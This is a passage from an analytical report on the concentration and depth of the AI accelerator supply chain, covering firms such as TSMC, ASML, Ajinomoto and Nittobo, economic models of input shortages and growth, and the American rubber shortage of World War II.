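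By 2026, according to CNAS, logic wafers and memory had become the tight constraints, while packaging was easing. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100 per cent since late that year, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Logic became scarce even though AI designers had recently used only 12 per cent of the supply. That figure, from Epoch AI, pools several processes, whereas Rubin needs the 3-nanometre lines in particular, and TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple.

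Memory makers also have less of their ordinary production left to convert. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the quantity shipped grew by only about 4 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Most of the new fabs will not open until 2028.

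### Wafers, photoresist and gases

Logic and memory fabs both start with blank silicon wafers. Akimitsu reports that five firms supply 90 per cent of them. The five largest are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. They buy polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon, from chemical companies, which buy silicon metal from smelters that make it from quartz.

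China produces 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal, but the other 13 per cent, about 600,000 tonnes a year, is many times what chip wafers require. Most silicon metal goes into solar panels, silicones and aluminium alloys, so a government could divert some of it to chips, much as the War Production Board diverted metal from cars.

Photoresist is harder to replace. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical, all based in Japan, supply most of the resist that chipmakers have approved for high-volume EUV work. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, explain why a newcomer can't simply copy the recipe. A resist has to produce fine, smooth lines from little light, and these aims partly conflict. It must also release very few molecules during exposure, because they can contaminate the scanner's mirrors.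 A fab therefore tests a new resist together with its coating, developing, etching and inspection steps before using it in volume.

Sources of process gases vary widely. Fabs can get nitrogen from the air, often through a separation plant next door, but they buy silane and fluorinated gases from specialist suppliers. The consultancy Deloitte lists both as possible sources of supply problems. The fluorine comes largely from fluorspar, which the United States mined domestically during World War II and now imports almost entirely. Akimitsu gives no concentration figure for gases, and a single figure would not show the large differences between them.

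### The substrate and its glass cloth

The substrate is a stack of copper wiring and insulating film built up on both sides of a stiff core. The market-research firm QYResearch estimates that five companies earn about 72 per cent of substrate revenue. Unimicron of Taiwan and Ibiden of Japan are the largest, and none of the ten leading firms QYResearch names is American. Buyers can choose among several suppliers, but there is little spare capacity. According to a November 2026 headline in DIGITIMES's *News tagged ABF substrate* (2026), the shortage will last through 2028. Tesla and NVIDIA are reportedly paying about $2.8 billion towards new lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

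Nearly all substrate makers use an insulating film from Ajinomoto, the Japanese company best known for the seasoning MSG. Ajinomoto claims more than 95 per cent of the market for high-performance film, according to QYResearch's *ABF(味之素積層膜)*. It is not the only supplier, as the same listing says some large substrate makers in Japan and Taiwan have adopted a rival film from Sekisui Chemical. Counterpoint Research estimates that an advanced AI chip uses roughly ten times as much of the Ajinomoto film as a PC chip.

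The core contains glass cloth, which keeps the board from warping as the chip heats up. The best cloth uses glass that expands very little with heat. Nittobo, a Japanese company that started in textile spinning, has over 90 per cent of the market for cloth in package substrates, according to 小島 (2026), in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*. Nittobo had enlarged its plants for 5G equipment, but demand from that market fell short of expectations, and AI demand then used the added capacity.

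Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, names Nittobo and Taiwan Glass as the two largest makers of high-end cloth. Supply looks less concentrated here because the category is broader than low-expansion cloth and includes types for circuit boards. To make low-expansion cloth, a company has to master the glass recipe, melt the glass and draw it into fibre, weave it extremely thin and then pass customers' tests. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) describes three Taiwanese firms that are building a second source. Their new lines will add usable supply only once defects have fallen and customers have approved the cloth.

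Nittobo is expanding too. Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*, reports that the company will spend another 20 billion yen (about $127 million) and aims for 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029, which is growth of about 38 per cent a year. Five American technology companies plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Any of them could pay for Nittobo's expansion many times over, but they couldn't easily shorten the time it takes to build and qualify the lines.

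The B-29 programme could use a clock company and a chair maker because the work was ordinary, but the AI supply chain includes Ajinomoto and Nittobo because hardly anyone else can make their products.

### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu calculated Herfindahl-Hirschman indices for the AI supply chain as of July 2026. HBM scores 4,174, based on shares from Counterpoint Research, and advanced packaging scores 8,100, based on TrendForce figures. EUV lithography scores about 10,000 because ASML is the only maker, according to published studies. American competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 2.4 for HBM, 1.2 for packaging and 1 for EUV.

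The figure for packaging is 90 squared, which is a minimum because Akimitsu leaves out the squares of small, unnamed suppliers' shares. The HBM score matches shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent, and it falls to about 3,900 with the shares for the second quarter of 2026.

The same method gives the minimum figures in this table for wafers, logic, substrates, film and glass cloth, using the shares given above. For example, if five wafer makers split their 90 per cent equally, the index is 1,620, and any unequal split would raise it.

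| Step | Leading supplier | Concentration | US share | Qualified second source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90%; HHI at least 8,100 | At most 10% by ownership | Limited |
| HBM | SK hynix (South Korea) | 50%; HHI about 3,900 | 18% by ownership | Yes, but approval starts again with each generation |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90%; HHI at least 8,100 | At most about 10% by ownership | Not for an existing design |
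| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Top five 90%; HHI at least 1,620 | No American firm in the top five | Yes |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu (Japan) | A few firms; no index | Small | Yes, but changing recipe takes long tests |
| Process gases | Varies by gas | No index | Varies by gas | Varies by gas |
| Substrates | Unimicron (Taiwan) | Top five 72%; HHI at least 1,040 | None among ten leading firms | Yes, but capacity is short |
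| Insulating film | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Over 95%; HHI above 9,000 | No leading supplier | For some substrates |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan) | Over 90%; HHI above 8,100 | No leading supplier | Not yet in volume |
| EUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands) | 100%; HHI about 10,000 | No scanner maker, but a key subsystem | No |

Wartime airframes had a concentration index of about 950, and propellers about 1,700 by manufacturer. Several steps in the chip supply chain are far more concentrated than either. Other steps in the table, such as wafers and substrates, have moderate scores, and losing one firm there would hurt output without stopping it.

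Concentration rises and falls along the supply chain, although Akimitsu argues that it rises steadily from AI models at one end to raw minerals at the other. Substrates score lower than both packaging and the film and glass cloth that go into them, and the highest score belongs to a machine in the middle of the chain. The mineral scores also measure concentration among countries rather than firms. Gallium scores 9,804 because China makes 99 per cent of it. A country's share matters a great deal in a blockade, but it is weaker evidence of whether the industry knows how to build another plant.

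His paper makes a better point about cost, which is that when an input's price rises, the cost of the final product rises by the same percentage multiplied by the input's share of the total. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* reports a rumour that film prices will rise by 30 per cent, which would add only 3 to 6 per cent to the cost of a substrate. The film would therefore be 10 to 20 per cent of a substrate's cost and a much smaller part of an accelerator's, so the danger, as with the glass lantern's wick, is losing the supply.

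### Inside the EUV supply chain

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Each droplet turns into a hot plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors guide the light to a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and from there to the wafer.

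ASML reportedly makes only about 15 per cent of its extreme ultraviolet lithography machine itself. In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, VerWey (2024) counts about 5,000 suppliers and lists the important ones. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. Cymer in San Diego, which ASML owns, develops the light source that the laser drives. VDL, a Dutch company, makes the vessel in which the laser explodes tin droplets to produce the light, and much of the system that moves wafers.

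These firms have specialised suppliers of their own. Zeiss, for example, needs mirror blanks made of a material that barely changes size as it warms. Corning in the United States and Schott in Germany are among the few companies that sell suitable glass or glass-ceramic. Little public information is available about suppliers below this level, partly because ASML doesn't discuss its suppliers in detail.

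Chipmakers also need other machines and materials to use a scanner. Gilli and colleagues report that Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it afterwards. VerWey also lists the American firm Lam Research, which offers a dry alternative. Two or three companies, including Hoya and AGC of Japan, make the blank masks. Another Japanese firm, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on machines that inspect masks with EUV light.

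VerWey lists 18 components and related steps in EUV lithography, and US-based firms appear in ten of them. No US-based firm appears for mask blanks, mask writing, defect review, pellicles (the thin films that protect masks), mirrors, the source vessel, wafer handling or wafer measurement. An all-American scanner would therefore need at least eight new suppliers.

Even ten out of eighteen overstates the American position. Cymer and Trumpf make different parts of the same light source, and the scanner needs both. The entry for the laser names them together, which makes it look as if ASML could choose between them.

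Machines already in American fabs also depend on ASML's support engineers. According to Gilli and colleagues, about 10,000 of them work in customers' fabs. Each trains for close to a year in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before working alone. Gilli and colleagues describe one engineer who prevented a breakdown after feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose.

### Counting the tiers

The number of tiers depends on the path. The table below traces two paths from TSMC's packaging line, treated as the final maker, back to the mine. One goes through the substrate, which is part of the product, and the other through a machine that makes the memory.

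| Tier | Through the substrate | Through the EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ibiden: substrate | SK hynix: memory |
| 2 | Laminate maker: board for the core | ASML: scanner |
| 3 | Nittobo: glass cloth | Zeiss: mirrors |
| 4 | Mineral processor: silica and other ingredients | Glass maker: mirror blanks |
| 5 | Mine | Chemical company: purified ingredients |
| 6 | | Mine |

The accelerator has five tiers along the first path and six along the second. The B-29's outer wing also had six tiers between final assembly and the bauxite mine. By this measure, the AI supply chain is about as deep as the bomber's, though people often call it uniquely deep. The larger differences are that fewer firms can do each step in the AI chain and more of those firms are abroad.

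Small changes in the counting rules would change the total. Counting firms rather than stages would make TSMC's logic fab and packaging line one step. Cymer, the light-source maker, was a separate tier between ASML and the laser until ASML bought it, which removed the tier from the chart without changing the machine.

The number of parts also depends on what is counted. Gilli and colleagues give more than 100,000 components for an EUV scanner, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside its subsystems. The B-25 bomber's count of 165,000 similarly excludes the parts inside its engines and instruments. By the narrower count, the scanner may have fewer parts than the bomber. It is harder to make because its parts must stay within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom while the machine shakes, heats up and runs for months.

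Below about the fourth tier, counting equipment becomes arbitrary because the supply chain has no natural last tier. Zeiss needs polishing and measuring machines, the makers of those machines need machine tools, and the toolmakers need tools of their own. The chain also loops back on itself, because the control electronics in scanners contain chips, which are made in fabs.

### Steps the United States holds

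American firms are strongest at the start of the process. NVIDIA supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators. The market for chip-design software has an index of 2,030, and three firms hold 74 per cent of it. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and the third is a division of Germany's Siemens that began in Oregon.

The United States is also a leader in manufacturing equipment. Five firms have 70 per cent of the world market, and three of the largest equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American. Applied and Lam make machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material, while KLA specialises in inspection. Deloitte expects American etching technology to become a chokepoint for other countries. A concentration index for all equipment together could be as low as 980, which would look fairly mild, but a fab can't use an etching machine in place of a scanner.

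The United States also has a strength much earlier in the supply chain, in high-purity quartz. To make wafers, manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the crucible can spoil the crystal. Although ordinary quartz is one of the most common minerals on Earth, most of the purest natural quartz for this purpose comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. The main mining companies there are European-owned, but the quartz is on American soil.

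Micron is an American memory maker, but it has long made most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Its 18 per cent share of HBM revenue is therefore a poor measure of what factories in the United States could make if trade stopped. Cymer is harder to classify because it operates in San Diego but has a Dutch owner. In a mobilization, the location of a plant and its staff would probably matter more than its owners' nationality, at least until the plant needed a foreign part.

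America's foreign suppliers also depend on it. TSMC relies on American software and tools, and ASML can't complete a scanner without a light source from San Diego. This gives the United States considerable leverage, and it already coordinates with the Dutch government over which countries may buy EUV machines. But being able to stop an ally's production doesn't mean the United States could replace it. If it withheld etching machines from Taiwan, TSMC would find it harder to expand, and NVIDIA would be among the first customers to suffer.

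Khan (2021) similarly found in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that the United States and six partners together had an advantage at nearly every step, but that any one country, including the United States, would find it extremely hard and costly to bring the whole supply chain within its borders.

The United States once tried a limited version of this. In 1987, 14 leading American chip companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, to catch up with Japan. The government contributed $500 million over five years, and the companies matched it. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), SEMATECH aimed to make chips with details as small as 0.35 micrometres by 1992, using only American-made equipment. It had met its targets by the mid-1990s, but by then the equipment industry had become so international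 that the American-only rule looked impractical. SEMATECH's results are encouraging about what a well-funded group can do with existing firms, but its task was easier than making today's most advanced chips, since 0.35 micrometres is about 26 times the wavelength of the EUV light used to make them.

### Hidden suppliers, spare capacity and small shares

Surveys list only the suppliers that somebody has thought to look for. Akimitsu's main tables cover memory, packaging, lithography, several minerals and electricity, but have no entry for glass cloth, insulating film or photoresist. Yet 小島 describes the shortage of glass cloth as slowing the whole industry's expansion. A planner who relied on the index alone would have missed that shortage, and similar products may well exist two or three tiers further back in the supply chain.

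Market shares also don't measure spare capacity. TSMC's share of leading-edge logic was about the same in early 2025, when its 3-nanometre lines had room for more work, as a year later, when they were full. A large order could have raised output within months in early 2025, but by early 2026 more output required a new fab, which takes two to four years to build.

Outsiders often can't tell which situation they are in. Ajinomoto's chief executive said the company expected to meet demand until 2030, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. Song (2026), a reporter for the Korean business site Edaily, wrote in August that Ajinomoto's lines were full and that it was giving AI chips priority over other uses. Both could be true if the chief executive was counting on planned expansion or on turning away less urgent orders. Ajinomoto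 has over 95 per cent of the market, so almost no other company is in a position to know.

A small share is also hard to interpret, since a country may be unable to produce more or may find it cheaper to buy abroad. For gallium, the reason is mostly price. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Western countries still refine about a third of the world's alumina, and the liquid they process contains dissolved gallium, but they recover almost none of it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc operations could yield five times the current world output of gallium. Refineries would need money and time to add recovery equipment, but the method is known and they would not need a new mine. Gallium also matters less to the accelerator than its score suggests, because it goes mainly into power, radio and optical chips rather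 than silicon processors.

The United States makes no primary gallium and no EUV scanners, so a survey would record its share of both as zero. The lack of scanners is much harder to fix than the lack of gallium. American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV lithography, and Intel approved $200 million for its own work on the technology in 1992. According to VerWey, the first products with chips made by EUV didn't go on sale until 2019, and the machines came from ASML.

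## Economic models: when a long or narrow supply chain limits output

Counting tiers by hand gives a different answer for every path through a supply chain. Economists can calculate a single length for each product's chain from input-output tables, which record purchases between industries and which Binder also used. Other models estimate how much output falls when an input runs short and how long it takes to replace that input. The models generally suggest that a longer chain mostly adds cost and delay, while a single narrow step with no substitute can stop production.

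### Average length since 1947

Fally (2012), in *Production Staging*, gives each product one stage of its own and adds the stages of its inputs, in proportion to what the producer spends on them:

Nᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ μᵢⱼNⱼ

Here Nᵢ is the average number of stages behind product i, and μᵢⱼ is the value of input j in each dollar of product i. Suppose a steelworks buys no inputs. A rolling mill spends 40 cents of each dollar of sales on steel from the steelworks, and a bucket maker spends 50 cents of each dollar of sales on sheet from the mill. The steel has 1 stage, the sheet has 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, and the bucket has 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7. Three plants handle the metal, but the average is below two because the bucket maker adds half the bucket's value.

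A mirror-image formula gives a product's distance from the final buyer:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ φᵢⱼDⱼ

φᵢⱼ is the share of product i that industry j uses as an input. Antràs, Chor, Fally and Hillberry developed the distance measure further in a 2012 paper and call it upstreamness. In the American tables for 1992, primary aluminium has a distance of 4.28. A car has 2.79 production stages behind it, and packed meat has the most of any product, at 3.49.

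Fally applied the formulas to American tables from 1947 to 2002. The average product had fewer than two stages in every table except those for 1947 and 1958, and the average fell by more than 10 per cent over the period. The growth of services, which need few stages, explains only part of the decline. For manufactured goods and commodities other than petroleum, the average fell from 2 to 1.6. Changes in relative prices explain little of this drop. The share of value shifted from industries at the start of the chain to those near the final buyer.

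These results contradict the common claim that supply chains have steadily deepened, at least for the United States and when measured by value. But the longest paths did not necessarily get shorter. If the bucket maker spends more on its own design and advertising and charges more for the bucket, its average number of stages falls even though the metal passes through the same three plants. Research-intensive industries had fewer stages than others in 1992, but since 1967 they had tended to gain stages relative to the rest. The figures end 17 years before the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale, so they are weak evidence about AI accelerators.

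The average number of stages is a better guide to cost than to risk. If every shipment between plants costs an extra 1 per cent of its value, this adds 2.79 per cent of a car's value to its cost, which a country at war could easily bear. The glass lantern has an average of 1.0025 stages, almost the lowest possible, but its maker had to stop work for lack of an irreplaceable 5-cent wick.

### Single-source inputs in industry tables

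Economists sometimes divide supply chains into snakes, in which goods pass from plant to plant in sequence, and spiders, in which many parts meet at one assembler. Fally notes that his average number of production stages measures the length of a snake but not the number of parts in a spider. The average is the same whether a firm splits an order among ten suppliers or gives it all to one. It also stays the same if the firm switches from an American supplier to a foreign one, because Fally assumes that an import has as many stages behind it as the American version. He found no significant link between the number of stages and the share of output held by an industry's four largest firms.

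More detailed tables would help only a little. When Fally merged narrow product categories into much broader industries, the averages changed by less than 1 per cent, so a coarse table is good enough for counting stages. But a table of industries cannot identify firms. The detailed American tables put processors, memory chips and solar cells in one industry, and lithography and etching machines in another. They can show that chipmakers spend billions of dollars on machinery, but not that one kind of machine comes only from ASML. They also hide Ajinomoto's insulating film and Nittobo's glass cloth within industries that have many suppliers.

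### Output after the loss of an input

The strictest model is fixed-proportions production, in which every unit of output needs a set amount of each input:

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …)

Y is output, each x is the supply of an input, and each a is the amount of that input needed per unit of output. The input that is scarcest relative to the amount required limits output, as when packaging limits the number of accelerators a firm can ship.

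Most economic models allow some replacement of one input by another. They often use the constant-elasticity form, which for two inputs is

Y = [s·xʳ + (1 − s)·zʳ]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here x is the supply of the scarce input and z is the supply of everything else, both as fractions of normal. The parameter s is the scarce input's normal share of cost, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches fixed proportions. At σ = 1 it becomes Y = x^s · z^(1 − s), and each input's share of cost stays the same whatever its price.

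Suppose an input makes up 5 per cent of cost and a blockade removes 90 per cent of it, while all other inputs stay at their normal level. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so output is 1 ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95), or 69 per cent of normal. The table gives results for other elasticities, and for a smaller and a larger cut.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a 10% cut | Output after a 90% cut | Output after a 99% cut |
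|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 69% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 14% | 1% |
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 1% |

Multiplying an input's share by the size of the cut gives the correct loss of output only if other inputs can replace the missing one perfectly. For an input with a 5 per cent share that is cut by 90 per cent, that loss is 4.5 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.1, the loss is 86 per cent.

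In the column for a 10 per cent cut, the first three elasticities give almost the same result. A firm that has been through several shortages of that size in peacetime could therefore still misjudge what a blockade would do.

An elasticity of 1 implies that a factory with 1 per cent of its normal supply can still produce 79 per cent of its normal output. This is implausible for an accelerator maker with 1 per cent of its normal memory supply, so an elasticity of 1 is not a neutral middle assumption either. If the supply disappears completely, the formula gives zero output at any elasticity of 1 or less.

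The elasticity also depends on how long users have to adapt. An engineer can't replace a missing memory stack this week, but may be able to design a chip that needs less memory in a few years, much as the Maritime Commission planned the Liberty ship around an older engine. The wartime losses of rubber and ball bearings are better tests of substitution than the Liberty ship, because users had to find substitutes after the supply had failed.

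For machines such as scanners, the table applies to how fast a fab can expand rather than to its current output, because the fab can keep using the machines it already has.

### Small inputs and the whole economy

An old result in economics, Hulten's theorem, seems to say that small industries can't do much harm. When one producer's productivity changes slightly, total output changes in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP:

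d log Y / d log Aᵢ = λᵢ

Aᵢ is the producer's productivity and λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP. By this rule, if productivity falls by 10 per cent in an industry whose sales equal 0.1 per cent of GDP, total output falls by about 0.01 per cent.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that the rule is only a first approximation and can be badly wrong for large shocks. They compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4 per cent of American GDP. The rule gives both the same importance, yet a large cut in electricity would do far more damage, because most machines have no other source of power, while shoppers can go to other shops. As an essential input gets scarcer, buyers spend a rising share of their income on it, so its λ grows and each further cut reduces output by more than the one before.

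Their second-order formula adds this effect. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, it raises the estimated loss from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent of world output. Even the higher estimate is below 1 per cent, so a shortage of an important input doesn't always make output collapse.

Losing some of an input also reduces output by more than adding the same amount raises it. In the example above, with an elasticity of 0.5, losing 90 per cent of the input cuts output by 31 per cent, while doubling its supply adds less than 3 per cent. A government that spends on whatever is easiest to expand may therefore get very little extra output.

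Baqaee and Farhi distinguish substitution between industries from substitution within them, which matters a great deal for chips. Different industries' products tend to be hard to substitute for one another, at least in the short run, and some studies they cite find elasticities close to zero. Firms within an industry are usually much easier to replace. For example, a bomber plant that lost one of many possible bracket makers could order from another. When an input has only one supplier, that firm makes up the whole industry, so its failure has the effects of an industry-wide shock.

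Their model has limits for wartime planning. Like the GATE model, it treats every shortage as a matter of price. It also measures total output, and the accelerator industry is such a small part of the world economy that its suppliers could fail and stop the production of compute with only a modest effect on GDP.

### When a long chain costs time

Suppose a country loses three inputs, and replacing them takes 3, 4 and 5 years. If three teams can start at once, the country has all three after 5 years. If each team has to wait for the one before it to finish, the work takes 12 years. The number of missing inputs and the total effort are the same in both cases.

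A longer supply chain takes longer to replace only when one replacement depends on another. New glass cloth and new photoresist can be developed at the same time. A scanner needs mirrors, and the mirrors need blanks, so a country starting from nothing might have to take some of those steps in order. But the work could still overlap, because engineers could practise polishing on stored blanks or design the scanner around the mirrors they expected to get. If each later project could start a year before the previous one finished, the 12 years would shrink to 10. More funding can help projects overlap, but engineers may have to redo work if an early part turns out differently from the plan.

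Delay also slows growth that feeds on itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series of 2026 behind Binder's growth estimate, has a simple model of this:

g = a·e^(−gτ)

The growth rate is g, the yearly output of new capital per unit of existing capital is a, and the delay in years before new capital starts work is τ. If a is 1 and there is no delay, the capital stock doubles about every 8 months. With a two-year delay, it doubles about every 20 months. Doubling a would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with a two-year delay it shortens the doubling time only from 20 months to 14, because most of that time is spent waiting for new capital to start work.

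### Many replacements by one deadline

A country cut off from its allies would need many replacements, and a single missing one could hold up the product. Suppose it needs 50, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being ready on time. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 50 are ready is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 per cent. For an even chance of having all 50 on time, each replacement would need a 98.6 per cent chance.

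Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this kind of multiplication. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Leaving capital aside, expected output in the model is

E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

Production requires n tasks, B is output per worker when everyone does the job perfectly, and each q is the average fraction of the product's value that one worker preserves. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product, or that the worker always reduces its value by 5 per cent. In this model, a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones.

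Small differences in quality therefore compound. With 50 tasks, workers with a q of 0.99 preserve 61 per cent of the value, while those with a q of 0.95 preserve 8 per cent. Chipmaking is an extreme case because it has so many steps. If a mistake at any of 1,000 steps ruins a chip, 99.9 per cent reliability at each step leaves 37 per cent of chips working, and 99.99 per cent leaves 90 per cent. A domestic supplier may be of little use even if its product is nearly as good as the foreign one.

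Kremer also considers tasks done in sequence, where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. In this version, the most skilled workers end up at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys something more valuable. Advanced packaging is such a stage, since an error can ruin a finished processor and several stacks of memory. Kremer supports the model by showing that it fits several broad facts about wage and income gaps between countries. He designed it to explain those gaps, not to forecast how a supply chain would recover.

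Kremer explicitly assumes that different workers make mistakes independently. The 8 per cent figure similarly assumes that delays to different projects are independent, which is doubtful for emergency replacements because the 50 projects would probably need the same clean-room engineers, precision tools and test equipment. Suppose these are plentiful nine times out of ten, giving each project a 99.5 per cent chance of finishing on time, and scarce one time in ten, when each project's chance drops to 54.5 per cent. Each project still has a 95 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all 50 finish on time rises from 8 to about 70 per cent. When the shared resources are scarce, about 23 projects are late on average.

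Competition for the same people can instead lower the chance that all 50 projects succeed. If each project can finish only by taking engineers from another, that chance could be zero. A 95 per cent chance of success for each project therefore implies only that the chance of all 50 succeeding is between 0 and 95 per cent.

One remedy is to pay two teams to work on every replacement. If the teams are independent, at least one of each pair is ready 99.75 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of having all 50 replacements from 8 per cent to 88 per cent. The second team adds much less if both are waiting for mirror blanks from the same factory.

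A missed deadline is also easier to recover from than the calculation implies. Managers can move people to whichever project is behind, as General Arnold's officers did with the missing B-29 parts in Kansas, and a stock of the old input may last until the new one arrives. The 8 per cent is better treated as a reason to build slack into a plan with 50 essential parts than as an estimate of the plan's chance of success.

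### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Input-output tables can also show how quickly an economy could grow if it had unlimited workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks this about an economy in which robots and AI do all the work but production methods stay as they were in 2017. It divides output into three uses:

x = Ax + Wx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, A lists the inputs it uses up, W lists the equipment and buildings that wear out, and B lists the equipment and buildings it must own. The highest g that satisfies the equation is the fastest rate at which the economy could reproduce its own capital if it reinvested everything. An economy growing at that rate would consist largely of construction, machinery and metals.

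The results below are for plants assumed to run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row adds a cost to the row above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to enter use, buildings 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
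| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The actual American economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine makers to start at these rates. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the transition and finds that energy output would take about four years to double the first time and roughly half as long the second.

Chips play a small part in the fastest-growing economy, where data centres make up 0.5 per cent of output and robot manufacturing 1.4 per cent. The series shows a larger slowdown from a tenfold rise in their cost than Binder's article does. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, growth at today's working hours falls by about two-fifths, from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. That is still very fast by historical standards.

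The estimate's larger problem is its assumptions about imports. The main calculation describes a closed economy, with no foreign trade. The model of the transition keeps net exports at their present level and requires all additional output to come from domestic capacity. Both assume that American industry can already make every product in the tables and only has to make more. They also treat all output within an industry as interchangeable, dollar for dollar. If American firms make more etching machines, the model counts the result as more chipmaking machinery, including the scanners that no American firm makes. The equation requires strict proportions between industries but allows free substitution within them, so it misses the limit that a single-source input places on output.

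Including longer delays does not fix this. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes the time needed to commission a fab and 90 days to process each wafer, though it assumes that advanced AI could shorten both by about two-thirds. It leaves out order backlogs, on the grounds that time spent in a queue differs from the time needed to build something. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating long-run growth, since an expanding industry can eventually clear its backlog, but in the first years of a mobilization, a buyer at the back of ASML's or Nittobo's queue would get nothing.

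AI that could do any engineer's work might well learn to make scanners and glass cloth too, but the estimate includes no time for this.

The series also shows that, again assuming free labour, the growth rate calculated from American tables has more than halved since 1947. Factories have replaced workers with machinery, so each unit of output now requires more equipment, which an economy takes longer to reproduce than to put to work. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton. The wartime economy could expand partly because so much of its capacity consisted of people it could hire and train.

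## Wartime cutoffs: rubber in the United States and ball bearings in Germany

Economists can assume almost any elasticity of substitution for an input that has never run short. Two wartime shortages give better evidence of how well countries can replace a missing input. In 1942 Japan captured the plantations that grew nearly all of America's rubber, and in 1943 American bombers hit the factories that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Both countries still produced huge numbers of weapons, though the production totals leave out most of what they sacrificed to do it.

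### The loss of natural rubber

Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost all the rubber plantations in Southeast Asia. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts the loss at 97 per cent of American supply. The United States grew almost no rubber at home. About 70 per cent of the rubber it used went into tyres, for which manufacturers had no other suitable material. The figures below are in long tons of 2,240 pounds.

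| Year | Rubber consumed | Natural rubber in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 591,000 | 125,800 |
| 1941 | 781,259 | – |
| 1942 | 394,442 | 634,152 (April peak) |
| 1943 | 488,525 | 139,594 (December) |
| 1944 | 710,783 | 93,650 (December) |

The April 1942 rubber stock would have lasted less than ten months at the 1941 rate of use. Imports from 1942 through 1945 totaled 583,053 tons, 57 per cent of imports in 1941 alone.

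Other growers could not fill the gap. Officials expected 120,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1944 and got 32,800. Plantations had never succeeded there. Henry Ford lost about $20 million over 17 years in the Amazon, where a leaf blight killed trees that stood close together. Firestone's plantation in Liberia did better, but it never met more than about 2 per cent of American needs.

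The most important remaining source was Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), a British colony that stayed in Allied hands. A joint British and American board redirected its rubber to the United States and the Soviet Union, and Field writes that the United States would otherwise have run out in 1944. The country still needed rubber from an ally after its synthetic rubber plants were running, although synthetic rubber is a favourite example of American self-reliance.

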